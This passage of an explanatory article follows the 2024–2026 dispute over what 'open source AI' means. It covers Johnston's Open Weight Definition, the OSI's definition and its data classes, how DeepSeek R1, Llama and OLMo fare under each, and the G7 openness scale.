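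Board members thought having no definition would be worse. At a public session the day after the release, Gaël Blondelle said vendors were already calling things open source that clearly were not (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). A definition at least gave the OSI grounds to object to such claims.

### Johnston's compromise

Johnston would have preferred to require data under open licences, but on 9 October he proposed a compromise, "Require training datasets but accept Open Access data". This would have let developers train on any publicly accessible data, even if it was not licensed for reuse. Karsten Wade, an open source advocate who had helped to review models for the OSI, similarly proposed keeping the OSI's open and public data classes and dropping the obtainable and unshareable ones. Johnston said this would resolve nearly all his objections.

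His main example was Common Crawl, a huge free collection of web pages. The organisation behind it does not own the copyright in the pages and cannot license them, but anyone can download them. Johnston compared his proposal with a decision by Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux. The Open Source Definition was based on Debian's guidelines. In 2022, after two decades of resistance, Debian agreed to include proprietary firmware, the software built into hardware, in its installer. He suggested that Debian could likewise keep models whose data is not fully open in a separate section.

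One respondent liked the compromise but said that Debian could not store the data even in its non-free section. Being able to read a web page does not give Debian the right to distribute copies. Johnston wrote the next day that nobody had to redistribute the data, because others were already hosting it.

Johnston accepted that a model would stop qualifying as open source if its data disappeared, even though this could depend on third parties. He planned a machine-readable list that would let software check that each file was still available and unchanged. The OSI's rule is more lenient because it relies on a description if public data disappears. The difference could affect whether Pythia qualifies, since its training data faced a legal challenge in the United States.

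According to another reply, Japanese law had since 2009 allowed people to train AI on the contents of Common Crawl without a licence, provided they did so in Japan. This supported Johnston's view that public data was usable, but it also showed that whether it was usable depended on the country. The person who replied about Debian wrote that Common Crawl was relying on "fair use" in the United States, and believed that no court had yet tested this exception to copyright for that purpose.

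The compromise also fits poorly with Johnston's warning about lawsuits, because Common Crawl contains copyrighted work too. He argued that owners had already had a chance to get their pages removed, and that any one work was a tiny part of the dataset. Those points may reduce the risk of a lawsuit without eliminating it.

Even so, the compromise answered much of the OSI's argument about a tiny niche, which was aimed at people who wanted only freely distributable data. Johnston was not asking for that himself. He claimed that nobody seriously was anymore, but he was wrong, since the Free Software Foundation announced in October that it would require training data to respect all four freedoms. He and the OSI still disagreed about data that users would have to buy or could not get at all.

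### The definition since 2024

The OSI kept all four classes in version 1.0. Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* reported that within days Johnston was promoting a petition to recognise only the existing Open Source Definition. He told Cassel that the Free Software Foundation and Debian had already rejected the OSAID. His claim about Debian was premature, because some of its developers were still calling for a resolution.

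Mozilla, SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation were among the first to endorse the OSAID. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that promotes open technology for development, was another early endorser, but it proposed to keep requiring open training data under its own standard. Johnston supported that requirement in a statement in November. The OSI had no objection, since it describes the OSAID as a minimum that others may add to.

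The OSI has since done more work on data without changing its rule. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper written in partnership with the OSI, Tarkowski (2025) recommended looking beyond open data to "data commons". Ten months after the release, the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) again accepted detailed information in place of data that a developer could not distribute. It gave further legal reasons, for example that patients may agree to the use of their records in research but not to their publication. Perens, sceptical of the new focus, told FOSS Force (*Avoid OSAID*, 2025) that the OSI might struggle to win respect on data governance because there were "other, more trusted, voices".

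The same OSI report gave Johnston some support on two points. He had predicted that more open data would become available, and the OSI now welcomed models trained entirely on open data and the Common Pile, a large open dataset from EleutherAI. The OSI also complained that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights alone, so the definition had not stopped open washing.

In May 2026 the OSI's website still showed version 1.0 of the definition. Its forum announcements from February to September that year covered a new executive director and work with the G7 on AI openness, but no revision.

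## The Open Source Alliance and the Open Weight Definition, from 2025

Johnston went from attacking the OSI's definition to leading a rival body in about six weeks. In November 2024, a month after the OSAID came out, Johnston published a blog post claiming that the OSI had "killed its Open Source community with censorship". Around the same time, the French government opened a competition for projects to present at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of world leaders and technology companies in Paris the following February. On 12 December it named Johnston's Open Source Alliance (OSA) as one of the winners, although the OSA had not yet formally launched.

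The French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024) confirms the selection, listing the OSA among 35 "Convergence AI" challenges, with the aim of "uniting global Open Source communities to shape the future of software freedom". According to the French government's *France 2030* (2025), more than 100 applicants entered within four working days, and a jury from several ministries chose the winners. The others included a firefighting robot and a system for detecting oxygen deprivation in newborn babies. The jury evidently thought Johnston's project worth showing, but it was not ruling on his dispute with the OSI. Johnston said the French state was supporting the winners, though it is unclear whether the OSA received any money.

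### Standard-bearers and "Open Source 2.0"

On 6 January 2025 the OSA asked for nominations of "standard-bearers", who could be individuals, projects, organisations or government departments. In its announcement, *Nominate Leaders for Global AI Governance Convergence Challenge at AI Action Summit* (2025), the OSA complained that "legacy centralised stewardship" had left other countries without a voice while someone else made "unilateral decisions" for them. This description fits only the OSI, although the announcement did not name it.

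Johnston's plan had two stages. First, each standard-bearer would keep a copy of the Open Source Definition (OSD) available, adapted to its country's language and laws. With many custodians, no single organisation could change what open source meant. The standard-bearers would then work together on a revision, "Open Source 2.0". The OSD was revised ten times in its first decade, but had stayed at version 1.9 since 2007.

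The revision was meant to address gaps concerning data, which the OSD does not mention, and cloud computing, Johnston's earlier subject. Many open source licences require people to share their improvements only when they distribute the software. A company that runs an improved program on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet does not distribute it, so it can keep the improvements to itself.

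The complaint about countries without a voice was only partly fair. The OSI had consulted people from more than 35 countries about the OSAID, but its own board made the final decision. Johnston wanted to share out that power. Spreading copies of the OSD would not have done so, because anyone could already copy the text and the OSI's influence did not come from possessing it. The two stages also conflicted, since the more custodians a definition has, the harder it is for them all to agree on a new version.

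Nominations were due to close after six days, on 12 January, but the OSA accepted late ones until the end of the month. It promised to announce the chosen representatives at the summit. Johnston promoted the plan at a discussion session at FOSDEM in Brussels on 2 February and in a London talk three days later. In his summary of the London talk, *Open Source 2.0*, Johnston (2025) said he wanted to avoid "the fragmentation of new and conflicting definitions". By then he had published a new definition himself, though it arguably did not conflict with the OSD because it defined a different term.

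### The Open Weight Definition

OSS Capital, an investment firm that backs open source companies, had already published a first draft of an open weights definition in June 2023 and asked for comments. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, Meeker (2023), a licensing lawyer and partner at the firm, explained that developers needed a standard soon so they could choose between models. She therefore left privacy, ethics and the rights in training data to other projects. She expected the hardest part to be deciding what a publisher had to disclose, rather than what the licence had to permit. OSS Capital had also agreed to sponsor the OSI's work on a definition, and hoped the two efforts would fit together.

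Johnston's version, the Open Weight Definition (OWD), was instead meant to protect the term "open source" by giving companies another name for a model released without its training data. The OSA presented a draft on 22 January 2025 at the Paris Open Source AI Summit, a smaller event run by the French software company Linagora. In the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025), Johnston said he had based it on the OSD because the draft was aimed at vendors who wanted the open source label but were "not yet willing or able to deliver the data".

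He changed as little of the OSD as he could. Belshaw, in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, reproduces all ten criteria, which come to this:

- anyone may give away or sell the weights as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty
- the publisher supplies the finished weights in the form that people would actually use, and labels any compressed version as such
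- the licence allows people to modify the weights and to distribute the result on the same terms, though it may make them change the name
- the licence does not exclude any person, group or field of activity
- everyone who receives the weights gets the same rights, without having to sign another licence
- the licence does not tie the weights to one product or technology, or restrict other software that comes with them

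According to the OSA, the OWD protects two of the four freedoms, to use and to share, "but not necessarily to study or modify". The third item on the list does not quite fit that account, because it requires permission to modify, so a licence that banned fine-tuning would fail the OWD. In its February summary, the OSA wrote even more loosely that open weight models "may allow" limited modification.

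The two accounts can be reconciled by distinguishing permission to change a model from the means to do so. Suppose a bank downloads an open weight model to sort customers' complaints. It may fine-tune the model on its own letters and sell the improved version, but it cannot remove prejudiced passages from the original training text and retrain the model. The OWD guarantees the bank's right to modify the model but not access to the material it would need to retrain it.

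The OSD requires the form that a programmer would prefer for *modifying* a program, which Johnston took to be the training data in the case of an AI model. The OWD instead requires weights in the form in which a practitioner would *use* them, so a publisher can meet it without releasing any data.

The ban on excluding fields of activity also affects safety. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2025) summarises a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that people can misuse open weight models without the developers being able to detect it. Some developers try to limit misuse through their licences, but a licence that forbade using a model to design weapons would fail the OWD, just as a similar software licence would fail the OSD. Johnston does not seem to have publicly discussed this problem or catastrophic risk from AI. On safety,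 the OSA's announcements mention only that users without the data may struggle to deal with unfairness and bias.

### Testing three releases

Three kinds of release show how the OWD differs from the other two definitions.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, two days before the OSA's draft. It released the weights under the permissive MIT licence but did not publish the training data. It also did not publish the training code, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnston would not call R1 open source without the data. R1 also fails the OSAID, which requires the training code and detailed information about the data, but it easily passes the OWD.

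Meta releases Llama under its own licence. According to OpenUK, a company that builds a product on Llama and attracts 700 million users has to get a further licence from Meta, on unknown terms. This requirement breaks the OWD's rule that everyone who receives the weights gets the same rights without another licence. It also rules out open source status under the other two definitions, even without considering the data.

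A release passes all three tests if it includes weights, code and open data, all under open licences. The closest examples are OLMo, from the US research institute AI2, and Pythia. The publisher of such a release should call it open source, even though it meets the OWD's criteria, because the OWD's guidance reserves the term "open weight" for models whose data is missing or not suitably licensed.

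| Release | OSD, as Johnston reads it | OSAID | OWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under a permissive licence, no data (R1) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weights under a restrictive licence, no data (Llama) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weights, code and open data | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Llama's result is awkward for Johnston because he had called Llama "open weight" in December 2024, and it does not meet the definition he published the next month. The OWD was meant to give an honest label to companies that misused "open source", of which Meta was the best known. Meta could have used the new label without releasing its data, but it would have had to drop its licence restrictions.

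Johnston and the OSI also agree on all three releases. They disagree only about a fourth kind, in which a developer publishes the weights and all the code but describes the data instead of sharing it, as a hospital might do with patients' scans. The OSI would call that model open source, while Johnston would call it open weight.

In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at 68 prominent models. He left out OLMo and Pythia because they did not compete with the leading models. Twenty-eight of the 68 were closed. Of the other 40, half had weights under an OSI-approved licence and half had weights under a more restrictive one. The OWD's distinction between R1's kind of licence and Llama's therefore divided those 40 models evenly. None of them came with the full training code, so none could have met the OSAID, whatever data they came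 with. The question of data that had brought Johnston into the dispute made no difference to any model in the sample.

### Brock's support

The OWD's most prominent supporter was Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology. In a Forbes article, *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025), she argued for defining openness separately for each part of an AI system, such as the data and the weights. She thought this more practical than having "a small group" write a single definition that was not "fit for purpose", meaning the OSAID.

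Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands had already tried this approach. They listed 14 parts of a language model that a developer might open fully or partly, and checked more than 40 models against the list. A buyer who needs to know whether a model's data is available learns more from such a list than from a single label. But a lawyer or an official writing a rule usually needs a yes or a no rather than 14 separate answers.

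Brock also objected to building the law into a definition. She argued that if a privacy law prevents a developer from releasing some data, that is "irrelevant to any attempt to define openness", and the model is less open for a good reason. Her argument answers the OSI's exception for unshareable data better than most of Johnston's do, because it doesn't require anyone to show that the hospital could have released its scans.

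Brock, however, thought that trying to define "open source AI" at all was the wrong approach, while Johnston thought that the OSD already defined it, once people counted data as source code, and hoped to write the next version. The OWD suited both, since Brock could treat it as the standard for one component and Johnston as a second-best label for a whole model. They discussed the subject on the panel *The Meaning of Openness and AI* in London on 5 February (Villa, Brock and colleagues, 2025).

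Brock was not a detached judge, since the French government named OpenUK as an OSA partner. OpenUK also said the OWD would "take the pressure off open source", almost the same words as in the OWD's own introduction.

### Reception and adoption

Johnston presented the OWD at the summit on 11 February 2025. The Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025) called it "a complement, not a competitor" to the OSD. The day before, the French government had listed it among the ten main results of the 35 challenges, as a way "to regulate AI model openness", though its criteria were voluntary. The French government's programme (2025) gave the OSA and seven other winners a shared 35 minutes at the summit's business day, held at Station F, a centre for start-ups, rather than in the Grand Palais with the world leaders. Brock, who attended, reported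 that there was "not much (if any)" debate at the summit about what open source means for AI.

The OSA had promised a final version of the OWD for the summit. In March 2026 the project's GitHub page, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, was still marked "Draft v0.1". No AI company is known to have adopted the definition. R1 and many other models meet its criteria, but only because their publishers chose ordinary permissive licences, in R1's case before the draft existed.

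OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation project, is a licence written for AI models, so its adoption can be measured by counting the models that carry it. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, counts 48 models and groups of models from 12 publishers, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to use the licence for four of its model families. Publishers need a legal text to attach to their models, and OpenMDW provides one. The OWD tells them what they may call a model once they have chosen a licence, but they were already using "open weight" without asking anyone.

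The OSA also has few known members. In its list of results, the French government named Linagora and OpenUK as partners, along with "other industry stakeholders". If Johnston ever chose any standard-bearers, their names do not seem to have been published. No draft of Open Source 2.0 seems to have been published either, and there is no public sign that the OSA was active in 2026. Johnston had turned back towards the OSI within weeks of the summit. On 27 February 2025 he published instructions for getting a free OSI student membership, so that people could vote in its coming board election and "help maintain its meaning for AI".

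The distinction between open weights and open source has done much better than Johnston's document. In 2026 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a scale of AI openness with advice from the OSI. O'Grady describes its four levels:

- open source AI with open data, where everything is available under open terms
- open source AI, which must include the full training code but may leave out the data
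- open weights AI, which has weights and the code to run them under an OSI-approved licence
- weights available AI, where the licence restricts use

R1 would belong on the third level and Llama on the fourth, the same division that the OWD makes. The top two levels partly satisfy both sides of the 2024 dispute, since the G7 kept the OSI's name for models without all their data but ranked models with open data above them. O'Grady expected "open weights" to become the normal term and welcomed this for much the same reason as Johnston. Companies could advertise their openness without weakening the meaning of "open source". He does not mention the OWD, and Johnston's draft probably had little to do with the result, since Meeker and others had been using the term since at least 2023.

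The OSI now also publicly distinguishes open weights from open source. On its open weights page, it warns that without the training scripts and details of the data, outsiders can contribute little beyond "superficial fine-tuning". In September 2026 it summed up its position in the title of an article, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). It has also begun to reconsider its own definition, the OSAID, which O'Grady thought hardly anyone had adopted. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published on 10 November, reports on the first of a series of meetings about the OSAID's future.
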